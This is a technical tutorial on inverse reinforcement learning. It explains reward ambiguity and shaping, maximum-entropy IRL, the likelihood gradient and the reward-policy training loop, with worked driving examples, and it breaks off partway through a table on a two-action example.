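# Alternating reward fitting and policy training in inverse reinforcement learning: why it is unstable and how it can be avoided

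## What inverse reinforcement learning is, and why reward and policy are trained in turns

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each thing an agent can do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the algorithm is given behaviour, usually recordings of a skilled person or machine (the expert), and searches for a reward that explains it. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an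 optimal controller could recover the quadratic cost behind it, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from choices.

Inverse reinforcement learning is useful when a reward is hard to write by hand, as in driving. A hand-written reward for a self-driving car would have to list things such as red lights, pavements and pedestrians and give each a weight, including how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*, 2018). Recordings of human drivers already contain those trade-offs. Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use the same recordings. It fits a rule from situations to actions by supervised learning, and needs neither a reward nor access to the environment (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). But Cao and colleagues argue, following the economist Robert Lucas, that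 people's decision rules change when the conditions around them change, so predicting behaviour under new conditions requires the reward and not only the old rule.

### States, actions, return and occupancy

Take a driver on the way to work. The state s is everything relevant about the moment: the car's position and speed, the traffic, the colour of the next light. The action a is what the driver does, such as braking or turning. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a); the driver brakes, and the light may or may not turn green. Add a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum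 of its rewards:

```
return = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …  =  Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)
```

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

It helps to separate what the policy contributes to the return from what the reward contributes. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

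```
ρ_π(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

expected return of π = Σ_(s,a) ρ_π(s,a) · r(s,a)
```

For a careful driver, the occupancy measure ρ is large for cruising on the ring road and close to zero for running a red light. The expected return is the sum of rewards weighted by the policy's visit frequencies, so it is linear in r. If ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, the imitation gap under a given reward is the sum of (ρ_E − ρ_π) · r over all state-action pairs. Almost every algorithm in this field adjusts the reward to increase this gap, the policy to reduce it, or both.

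The IRL problem is to find a reward r under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, or nearly so. The inputs are demonstrations, which record the expert's states and actions, and either the transition probabilities or an environment in which to try actions.

### Too many rewards fit

Stated like that, the problem has useless solutions. If the reward is constant, such as zero everywhere, every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the driver's. A reward of 1 for each action that matches the driver's and 0 for all others also makes the driver's policy optimal, but it only restates what the driver did. Cao and colleagues give a similar example. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed a heuristic for choosing among the rewards that fit, which is to prefer one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

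Some of the ambiguity survives any such preference. Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes no optimal policy. A less obvious family of changes comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function f of the state and replace the reward by

```
r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s) − γ E[ f(s′) | s,a ]
```

This is reward shaping, and it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Along a trajectory, the first step's extra terms are f(s₀) − γf(s₁), the next step's are γf(s₁) − γ²f(s₂), and so on. On average, each subtracted term cancels with the next added one, leaving only f(s₀). Every policy's expected return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount.

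Ng, Harada and Russell were addressing a practical problem, which is that the hints engineers often add to a reward to speed up learning can backfire. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A designer then adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go round in circles and collect reward forever, which without discounting beats reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who saw this happen in a 1998 experiment, where their simulated bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the designer had also subtracted 3 for each step away from the goal, the hints would have cancelled around any loop. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse,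 that apart from positive rescaling, any other kind of added reward can change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

The same theorem that lets a designer add hints safely is a problem for IRL, because shaped and unshaped rewards produce the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell which is the true one. Even without shaping, the reward would be ambiguous because demonstrations usually cover only a small part of the state space. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards can both be consistent with everything the expert did but imply different actions in states the expert never entered. For example, recordings of a driver made only in summer do not determine the reward for driving on icy roads.

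### Entropy, and a unique optimal policy

The standard way out of the worst degeneracy is to change what "optimal" means. Instead of the return alone, let the agent maximise the return plus a bonus for randomness:

```
J(π, r) = E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α·H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

H(π(·|s)) = − Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)
```

H is the entropy of the action choice. It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when it picks uniformly at random, and α > 0 sets how much it counts. The policy that maximises J is the soft-optimal policy. Two functions describe it. The soft value V(s) is the best achievable reward plus entropy bonus from state s onwards, and the soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the same quantity once the agent has committed to action a:

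```
Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s,a ]
V(s)   = α log Σₐ exp( Q(s,a)/α )
π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α )
```

The soft-optimal policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), and V is a softened maximum of the Q-values. Suppose a driver can take the ring road, with Q = 1, or the town centre, with Q = 0. At α = 1, the soft-optimal driver takes the ring road 73% of the time, and V is about 1.31, which is above the hard maximum of 1 because of the entropy bonus. The driver takes the ring road more than 99.99% of the time at α = 0.1, and 52% of the time at α = 10.

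Why is there only one such policy? Fix a state and its Q-values, and consider any distribution m over actions. A line of algebra, substituting Q = V + α log π, gives

```
Σₐ m(a) Q(s,a) + α H(m)  =  V(s) − α · KL(m ‖ π(·|s))
```

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that is zero only when they coincide. Every m other than the soft-optimal one falls short of V(s). Ties, which in ordinary reinforcement learning let many policies share first place, cannot occur. The Q-values are unique too: Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, recall that one application of the Q and V equations shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate Q-functions by at least the factor γ, so two different solutions cannot coexist.

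With entropy in the objective, each reward determines a single policy, which varies smoothly with the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the optimal values are then differentiable in the reward, so gradients exist, whereas without entropy a tiny change in the reward can flip the best action. Every action also has some positive probability, so a single slip by the driver does not rule out an otherwise sensible reward. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, who often deviate from the optimum. Finally, the zero reward no longer explains all behaviour. If each state offers the same number of actions, it explains only a driver who acts uniformly at random.

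Shaping, however, remains. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π with positive probabilities, and for any function v of the state whatever, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its soft value:

```
r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) | s,a ]
```

The last two terms are a shaping term with f = v, so in a fixed environment, all rewards that give the same soft-optimal policy are shaped versions of each other. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 numbers. The policy has only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so it leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward, one per state. More demonstrations do not remove this freedom, because shaping also leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves as a lemma. *Invariance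 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies, with and without the entropy bonus.

The remaining ambiguity in the reward makes no difference when copying the driver on the same roads, but it can matter when predicting the driver on other roads. The shaping term contains an average over next states, so if the transition probabilities change while the recovered r(s,a) stays fixed, the extra terms no longer cancel. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant.

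### The likelihood and its gradient

With a unique policy for each reward, IRL turns into a familiar statistical problem. Let the reward depend on parameters θ, for example weights on features such as speed and hard braking, or the weights of a neural network. Write r_θ for the reward, and π_θ, Q_θ and V_θ for its soft-optimal policy, soft Q-function and soft value. Then choose the θ that makes the expert's actions most probable:

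```
L(θ) = E_expert [ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]
```

When γ is below 1, this is a discounted log-likelihood, in which later actions count for less. Gleave and Toyer note that it no longer corresponds to a proper probability distribution over trajectories, but the discount simplifies the algebra below.

From here on α = 1. The formula for the soft-optimal policy says that log π_θ(a|s) = Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s). Replacing Q_θ by its definition gives, for each step of a trajectory,

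```
log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) = r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) + γ E[ V_θ(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ ] − V_θ(sₜ)
```

This is the reward with a shaping term, for f = −V_θ, and so the cancellation from before applies again. Multiply by γᵗ, sum over t and average over the expert's trajectories. The value terms are

```
  γV_θ(s₁) + γ²V_θ(s₂) + γ³V_θ(s₃) + …
− V_θ(s₀) − γV_θ(s₁) − γ²V_θ(s₂) − γ³V_θ(s₃) − …   =   − V_θ(s₀)
```

and what remains is

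```
L(θ) = E_expert [ Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ]  −  E[ V_θ(s₀) ]
```

The log-likelihood equals the expert's expected return minus the soft value of the start state. A good reward therefore makes the expert's return high compared with the best that any policy could achieve. Raising the reward equally everywhere doesn't improve the log-likelihood, because the soft value rises as much as the expert's return.

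The cancellation assumes that two quantities match: the average of V_θ over possible next states, which appears in the formula for a single step, and V_θ at the states the expert actually reached, which appears in the sum. They agree on average over the expert's behaviour, but can differ by chance in a finite set of recordings, for example if the lights were green unusually often that week. Gleave and Toyer accept the cancellation as a reasonable approximation when there are many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that on finite data the identity is guaranteed when transitions are deterministic, and that random transitions introduce a correction term. Including this correction makes the optimisation harder. For rewards linear in θ, the right-hand side of the identity, with recorded averages in place of the expert's expectation, is concave and therefore easier to maximise than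 the exact likelihood of the same recordings, which is in general not concave. The algorithms that follow the gradient below in effect maximise the concave function.

That gradient needs the derivative of V_θ. Since V_θ is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, differentiating it weights each action's ∇Q_θ by exactly the probability that the soft-optimal policy gives the action:

```
∇V_θ(s)   = Σₐ π_θ(a|s) ∇Q_θ(s,a)
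∇Q_θ(s,a) = ∇r_θ(s,a) + γ E[ ∇V_θ(s′) | s,a ]
```

Substituting one line into the other, again and again, collects one ∇r_θ per time step along trajectories of π_θ. So ∇V_θ(s₀) is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients when π_θ drives, and

```
∇L(θ) = E_expert [ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ]  −  E_π_θ [ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ]

      = Σ_(s,a) ( ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π_θ(s,a) ) · ∇r_θ(s,a)
```

If the reward is a table with one entry per state-action pair, each entry changes by the expert's occupancy of that pair minus the learner's, so it rises where the expert goes more often than the learner and falls where the expert goes less often. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each weight changes by the same difference in feature counts. Suppose the discounted count of hard braking per trip is 1 for the recorded driver and 4 for the current policy. The gradient for the hard-braking weight is then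 1 − 4 = −3, so the update lowers the reward for hard braking.

Although π_θ depends on θ, the formula has no term for how the policy changes with θ, because π_θ is the maximiser and small changes of policy near a maximum have no first-order effect on the value. This simplification holds only at the maximum. If another policy π replaces π_θ, the same expression becomes the gradient of a different function, the expert's return minus J(π, r_θ). That function is never less than L(θ), because V_θ(s₀) is the highest value any policy can achieve. A step that increases this upper bound may decrease the likelihood.

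### Why the loop exists

The expert's half of the gradient comes directly from the recordings. The other half requires the visit frequencies of the policy that is optimal for the current reward, and computing that policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Each gradient step on θ changes the reward, so the next step requires the policy that is optimal for the new reward. Gleave and Toyer's textbook procedure solves for the soft-optimal policy, compares its average reward gradients with the expert's, takes one gradient step, and repeats. This is the reward-policy loop, with the reward updates as its outer loop and the policy training between them as its inner loop.

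IRL can be defined without such a loop. With the formula of Cao and colleagues, anyone who knows the expert's policy in every state and the transition probabilities can compute a reward directly. But demonstrations seldom show the policy in every state, and the easiest choice in that formula, v = 0, gives log π as the reward, which is correct but contains nothing beyond the behaviour it was meant to explain. Researchers who want a reward built from a few features, or one that a network can extend to unseen states, have to search for it among the rewards of that form. If they search by likelihood, they need V_θ and therefore have to train a policy.

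The same problem has an equivalent form with two optimisations side by side. The soft value of the start state is by definition a maximum over policies, so maximising L(θ) amounts to solving

```
min over r   max over π   { E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] + H(π) − E_expert [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] }
```

where H(π) now stands for the policy's total discounted entropy. For a fixed reward, the inner maximisation is policy training. The outer minimisation picks the reward under which, in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's reading, the expert is least suboptimal. Apart from the entropy, the expression in braces is the imitation gap with its sign reversed. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, write the problem in the opposite order, with a policy that minimises the gap and a reward that maximises it. In a finite environment with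 a convex set of rewards the order makes no difference to the optimal value, since the expression is linear in the reward and concave in the occupancy measure. A neural-network reward offers no such guarantee. Either way the problem has the shape of a two-player game, and this invites a shortcut that the likelihood view does not suggest so readily: update both players a little at a time, without waiting for either to finish.

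Training a policy to convergence after every reward change takes a lot of computation, which Zeng and colleagues describe as potentially prohibitive in high-dimensional problems. Stopping the training early takes less computation, but the policy then lags behind its reward, so the next reward update uses the wrong visit frequencies. The two updates can cycle without ever settling. A changing reward also makes policy training harder, because the learner's estimates of future returns are based on a reward that no longer applies. Chen and colleagues add that adversarial versions of the loop rely on brittle approximations and are highly sensitive to their hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by hand, such as step sizes.

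## The first algorithms: solving for a policy after every reward change

### A linear programme for a known policy

The first of Ng and Russell's three algorithms has no loop. It assumes a finite number of states, known transition probabilities and a complete list of what the expert does in each state. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice is called a₁ everywhere. Let P_a₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that choice, P_a the matrix for some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's expected returns V satisfy V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable next states:

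```
(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0      in every state, for every other action a
```

This condition is linear in the unknown R, so a linear programme can find R. A linear programme maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. As The Gradient recounts, Ng and Russell maximised the gap between the expert's action and the next-best one, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, and a cap on each reward keeps the gap finite. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) adds that the programme sums the gap over all states.

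Suppose a driver on a two-lane motorway can choose either lane at each step and always chooses the right-hand one. The optimality condition reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left), and the objective reduces to 2(R(right) − R(left)) − λ(|R(right)| + |R(left)|). If λ is below 2, the solution sets R(right) to the cap and R(left) to minus the cap. If λ is above 2, both rewards are zero, which is the degenerate solution again.

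Recordings seldom contain the complete list of choices that this condition requires, but they do give an estimate of the expert's return. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, that return is the same weighted sum of the expert's discounted feature counts. The condition then becomes that the expert's return is at least as high as every other policy's, which gives one inequality per policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

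Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories therefore generates inequalities only as needed. It starts with one random policy and uses a linear programme to find the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of it. Next it computes the optimal policy for those weights. If any policy violates the requirement, this one violates it most. The algorithm adds this policy to the list, solves the linear programme again against the longer list, and repeats for many rounds. This is already the nested form of the reward-policy loop, since each round includes a complete reinforcement-learning problem.

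### Abbeel and Ng: matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a stopping rule to the loop and bounded the number of rounds. They assumed k known features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, and an unknown true reward w\*·φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights w\* sum to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations μ(π) are its expected discounted feature totals, E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ], so its expected return under weights w is w·μ(π).

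If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then its return differs from the expert's by at most ε under every reward of this kind, including the true one. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing which reward is the true one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy π₀ and compute μ(π₀).
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximise the smallest of the gaps w·(μ_E − μ(πⱼ)) over all policies πⱼ found so far. Call that smallest gap t.
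3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
5. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 chooses the reward under which the expert outscores the closest earlier policy by as much as possible. The same calculation underlies support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Here one group contains only μ_E and the other contains all the earlier policies. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes each round as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from every earlier policy, then searching for a policy that the classifier classifies as the expert. Step 4 takes most of the computation. Toussaint's (2024) lecture slides, *Inverse RL*, label it "RL problem!".

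Suppose the expert in the two-lane example now spends 70% of the time in the right lane, and the algorithm starts with a policy that always drives on the left. The best separating weights favour the right lane, and the optimal policy for them always drives on the right. No weights now give the expert a higher reward than both policies, because any bonus for the right lane favours the always-right policy over the expert, and any bonus for the left lane favours the always-left policy. So t = 0 and the algorithm stops, even though neither policy drives like the expert.

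In general, the algorithm outputs a set of policies of this kind, with a guarantee that at least one does nearly as well as the expert, whatever the true weights. Abbeel and Ng suggested that a person could inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, a second optimisation can find the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations that lies closest to μ_E. The agent then draws one policy at the start of each trajectory, using those weights as probabilities. In the example, it would keep right on 70% of trips and left on the other 30%, so its average feature counts would match the expert's exactly, although no single trip would resemble the expert's. Abbeel and Ng stressed that their guarantee covers only performance, so the procedure may not recover the true reward. In the last round of the example, the best weights are equal for both lanes and so do not explain the expert's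 behaviour.

They proved that the loop stops after at most

```
n = O( k / ((1−γ)² ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ) ε) ) )
```

rounds. The proof is geometric. Take the point closest to μ_E among the mixtures found so far, and use the direction from that point to μ_E as the reward. The optimal policy for this reward goes at least as far in that direction as the expert does, so the line from the old point to the new policy passes closer to μ_E than the old point was. Each round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor as long as it exceeds ε. The bound depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. The argument also needs the old policies, since only a mixture gets steadily closer to the expert, while the newest policy by itself can be far away.

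The bound is loose. With 15 features and a target distance of 1% of the largest possible count of a single feature, the expression inside O(·) is about a million, but the experiments ran for about 30 rounds. The first experiment used a 128 by 128 grid. The agent had four moves, each of which failed 30% of the time and sent it in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 blocks, gave each block a positive reward with probability 0.1, and used one feature per block. The algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few recorded trajectories. Copying the expert's action in each state the expert had visited, and acting at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories.

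The second experiment used a motorway simulator in which the learner's car was always faster than the traffic. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, such as avoiding collisions ("nice") or hitting as many cars as possible ("nasty"). After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy for each style by inspection and judged that every one reproduced its style. The match could still be loose. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the chosen policy spent 32%. In another style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weights for that style include a small positive reward for collisions, although the demonstrator was not trying to hit anything.

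### Ziebart and colleagues: one distribution over paths

Many different mixtures can have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no rule for preferring one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the rule. Among all distributions over paths that match the expert's feature counts, take the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference that the counts do not require. When transitions are deterministic, this distribution is

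```
P(path) = exp( θ · f_path ) / Z(θ)
```

where f_path is the path's feature count, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) sums the exponential over all paths so that the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. For deterministic transitions this is the soft-optimal policy with α = 1 and no discounting. Finding the highest-entropy distribution is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the recorded paths, so the gradient is again the expert's feature counts minus the learner's.

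The learner's counts are an average over all paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by making two passes over the states. The backward pass starts with Z = 1 at the end of the trip and works towards the start:

```
Z_a(s) = exp( r(s) ) · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Z(s′)
Z(s)   = Σₐ Z_a(s)
π(a|s) = Z_a(s) / Z(s)
```

The forward pass places the traveller at the starting state and pushes the probability through the policy:

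```
D₀(s)     = 1 at the start, 0 elsewhere
Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ_s Σₐ Dₜ(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)
D(s)      = Σₜ Dₜ(s)
```

D(s) is the expected number of visits to s. Multiplying it by the features of s and adding up gives the learner's feature counts.

Suppose a driver can reach work by the ring road or through the town centre, where the route splits into two streets. The only feature is use of the ring road, with weight w, which starts at 0. The backward pass gives Z = 1 for each street, Z = 1 + 1 = 2 for the centre, Z = e⁰ = 1 for the ring road and Z = 3 for home. The policy therefore takes the ring road with probability 1/3 and the centre with probability 2/3, so each of the three routes is equally likely. If the recorded driver uses the ring road on 80% of trips, the gradient is 0.8 − 0.33 = 0.47. A step of size 1 raises w to 0.47. This changes the policy, which now takes the ring road 44% of the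 time, so both passes must run again. The weight stops changing when e^w/(e^w + 2) = 0.8, which gives e^w = 8 and w ≈ 2.1.

Ziebart and colleagues used a similar three-route example to criticize earlier probabilistic models, which chose each action according to the return of the best path after it. When all three routes have equal rewards, such a model splits the trips evenly at the first junction. The ring road then gets 50% of the trips and each street gets 25%, only because the two streets share a junction.

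When transitions are random, the backward pass is only an approximation because it averages the exponentials of future values instead of the values themselves. It therefore overvalues actions with uncertain outcomes. For example, it assigns about 3.3 to an action that leads to a soft value of 0 or 4 with equal chance, while the soft Q-function defined earlier would give 2. Ziebart and colleagues justified the approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour, and their own application had no randomness.

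That application used a road map of Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. The demonstrations came from GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, which the researchers split into about 13,000 trips. They dropped roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. The reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and used the same weights for all destinations. To save time, the researchers compared each recorded route with a limited set of reasonably good routes rather than all possible ones.

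| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Routes at least 90% the same | Average log-probability of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

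Maximum margin planning is related to Abbeel and Ng's method and looks for a reward under which the recorded route scores higher than every other route by a margin. The maximum-entropy model was significantly better on every measure, but it correctly predicted only about one percentage point more of the route's distance than the action-based model did. Its advantage in probability was larger. Its average log-probability was 1.06 higher, so it typically gave the driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did.

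### When a full solve per round stops being affordable

The inner loop took little computation in the taxi problem because the list of states was finite, the map specified exactly where each turn leads, and the algorithm could evaluate a new reward without anyone driving. Each gradient step required only some sweeps over a table. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that extends this approach to hundreds of millions of states by compressing the road graph and processing regions in parallel. The system uses a compute-intensive stochastic policy up to its planning horizon, then switches to a deterministic planner that needs less computation. The resulting routes were 16–24% better by the paper's measure of route quality.

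A robot arm has none of these advantages. Arora and Doshi note that the time to solve for a policy grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Putting a plate into a dish rack may involve 32 dimensions, including joint angles and velocities. Dividing each dimension into ten values would give 10³² states, compared with about 3 × 10⁵ for Pittsburgh. The transition probabilities are also unknown, because nobody has an exact model of how a plate slides against a rack. The backward pass cannot run without them, so the robot has to learn a new policy by trial and error after every reward change. In the worst case, the number of interactions this takes grows exponentially with the length of the task.

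### Guided cost learning: a policy that is only partly trained

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the maximum-entropy model and gave up the exact solve. They wrote the model in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Let R_θ(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory τ. The hard part of the likelihood is again Z, the sum of exp(R_θ(τ)) over all trajectories. They estimated it from M trajectories drawn from a sampling policy, where q(τ) is the probability density with which that policy produces τ:

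```
Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ wⱼ        with  wⱼ = exp( R_θ(τⱼ) ) / q(τⱼ)

∇L(θ) ≈ average of ∇R_θ over the demonstrations  −  Σⱼ ( wⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢ ) ∇R_θ(τⱼ)
```

The importance weights wⱼ correct for the difference between the policy that produced the samples and the soft-optimal policy that the gradient requires. A trajectory gets more weight if the current reward makes it likely but the sampler seldom produces it. If the sampler is soft-optimal, all weights are equal and the formula is the ordinary gradient.

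Earlier methods, such as relative entropy IRL from 2011, drew their samples from a fixed distribution. Finn and colleagues instead improved the sampler during training. In each round, the robot executes a few trajectories, five in the simulated tasks, and adds them to a pool of all earlier ones. The algorithm updates the reward, a neural network, on samples from the pool and the demonstrations. It then takes one policy improvement step, in which it fits a simple linear model of the dynamics to the new trajectories, computes a better controller under that model, and limits how far the controller can move from the previous one. The limit also keeps the policy from adapting too closely to a poor early reward. The policy never trains to convergence between reward updates, so the algorithm has a single loop and uses the same trajectories to train both the policy and the reward.

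The gradient estimate now depends on the importance weights. In the ring-road example, suppose the reward is already right, with e^w = 8, so that the soft-optimal policy takes the ring road 80% of the time, as the expert does, and the exact gradient is zero. Suppose also that the sampler lags behind and takes the ring road on only 1% of its trips. In a batch of 20 trips, there is an 82% chance that it never takes the ring road. The estimated share of ring-road trips is then zero, and the estimated gradient is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, which wrongly raises the reward. If one of the 20 trips does use the ring road, its importance weight is 8/0.01 = 800, while the other 19 trips together weigh about 38. The estimated share is then 95%, and the estimated gradient is −0.15.

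If the samples include no ring-road trips, nothing stops the reward for the ring road from rising further. Finn and colleagues found that with small batches their objective could become unbounded, and frequently did, until they added the demonstrations to the samples. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) explains why this helps. The weights vary wildly when the sampler misses trajectories with a high learned reward, and the demonstrations are such trajectories. But calculating the demonstrations' weights requires the density with which the expert produces each one, which is unknown. Guided cost learning approximates it by fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations.

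Some earlier work had recommended leaving out the division by q(τ). Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass with 40 demonstrations from known distributions. Without the division, the learned behaviour had about the right mean but far too much variance. A well-trained sampler already produces good trajectories more often, so weighting them by exp(R_θ) counts their reward a second time. In the ring-road example, this overestimates how often the learner takes the ring road, so the fit stops at too small a reward, e^w = √8 ≈ 2.8, and the resulting policy takes the ring road only 59% of the time. With the division, approximating the expert's density increased the divergence from the true distribution only modestly, from 231 with the exact density to 273.

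Finn and colleagues compared their method, guided cost learning, with relative entropy IRL on a real robot, using two tasks that people had demonstrated by moving the arm by hand. In the first, the robot had to put a plate into the correct slot of a rack without breaking it. With a hand-written cost function, the robot had cracked a plate during learning. Guided cost learning succeeded every time after 90 sampled trajectories, while relative entropy IRL never succeeded after 100. In the second task, the robot poured 15 almonds from one cup into another. Guided cost learning got 84.7% of them into the target cup, compared with 10% for relative entropy IRL.

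Those figures are for the policy trained alongside the reward. When Finn and colleagues kept only the learned reward and trained a new policy on it, the new policy still succeeded every time on the plate task, but the pouring score fell to 34%. They attributed the drop to the reward explaining the demonstrations only locally, because the sampler had explored only a small part of what the arm could do. For the hardest tasks, they advised running the whole procedure again in each new situation, or keeping the policy and discarding the reward. This advice is workable if the goal is only to complete the task, but it gives up the transferable reward that distinguishes IRL from copying.

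## A two-action example: when the loop settles and when it cycles

The reward-policy loop can already fail in a problem with one state and two actions, which is small enough to work through by hand. The example below is an illustration with invented numbers. A driver takes the ring road on 70% of mornings and the town centre on the other 30%. The learner takes the ring road with probability p. The ring road earns w, the centre earns 0, and each trip is a single decision, so

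```
imitation gap = 0.7·w − p·w = w(0.7 − p)
```

Reward updates increase this gap and policy updates reduce it, which makes the loop a zero-sum game. Its only equilibrium, the pair from which neither side can gain by changing alone, is p = 0.7 and w = 0. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) used the same game in *Training GANs with Optimism* to study generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another learns to tell it from real data.

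### Full best responses

Suppose w is limited to values between −1 and 1, and each side fully optimizes against the other's latest choice. If p is below 0.7, the gap is largest at w = 1, for which the best policy is p = 1. The learner then takes the ring road too often, so the gap is largest at w = −1, for which the best policy is p = 0. The inner loop finds an optimal policy every time, but p keeps jumping between 0 and 1. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a source of instability in larger problems too, because the optimal policy can change drastically from one round to the next.

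One remedy is to choose the reward against the average of all past policies, as in an algorithm that Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe. Starting from p = 0, the first ten rounds are:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
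| Average so far | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

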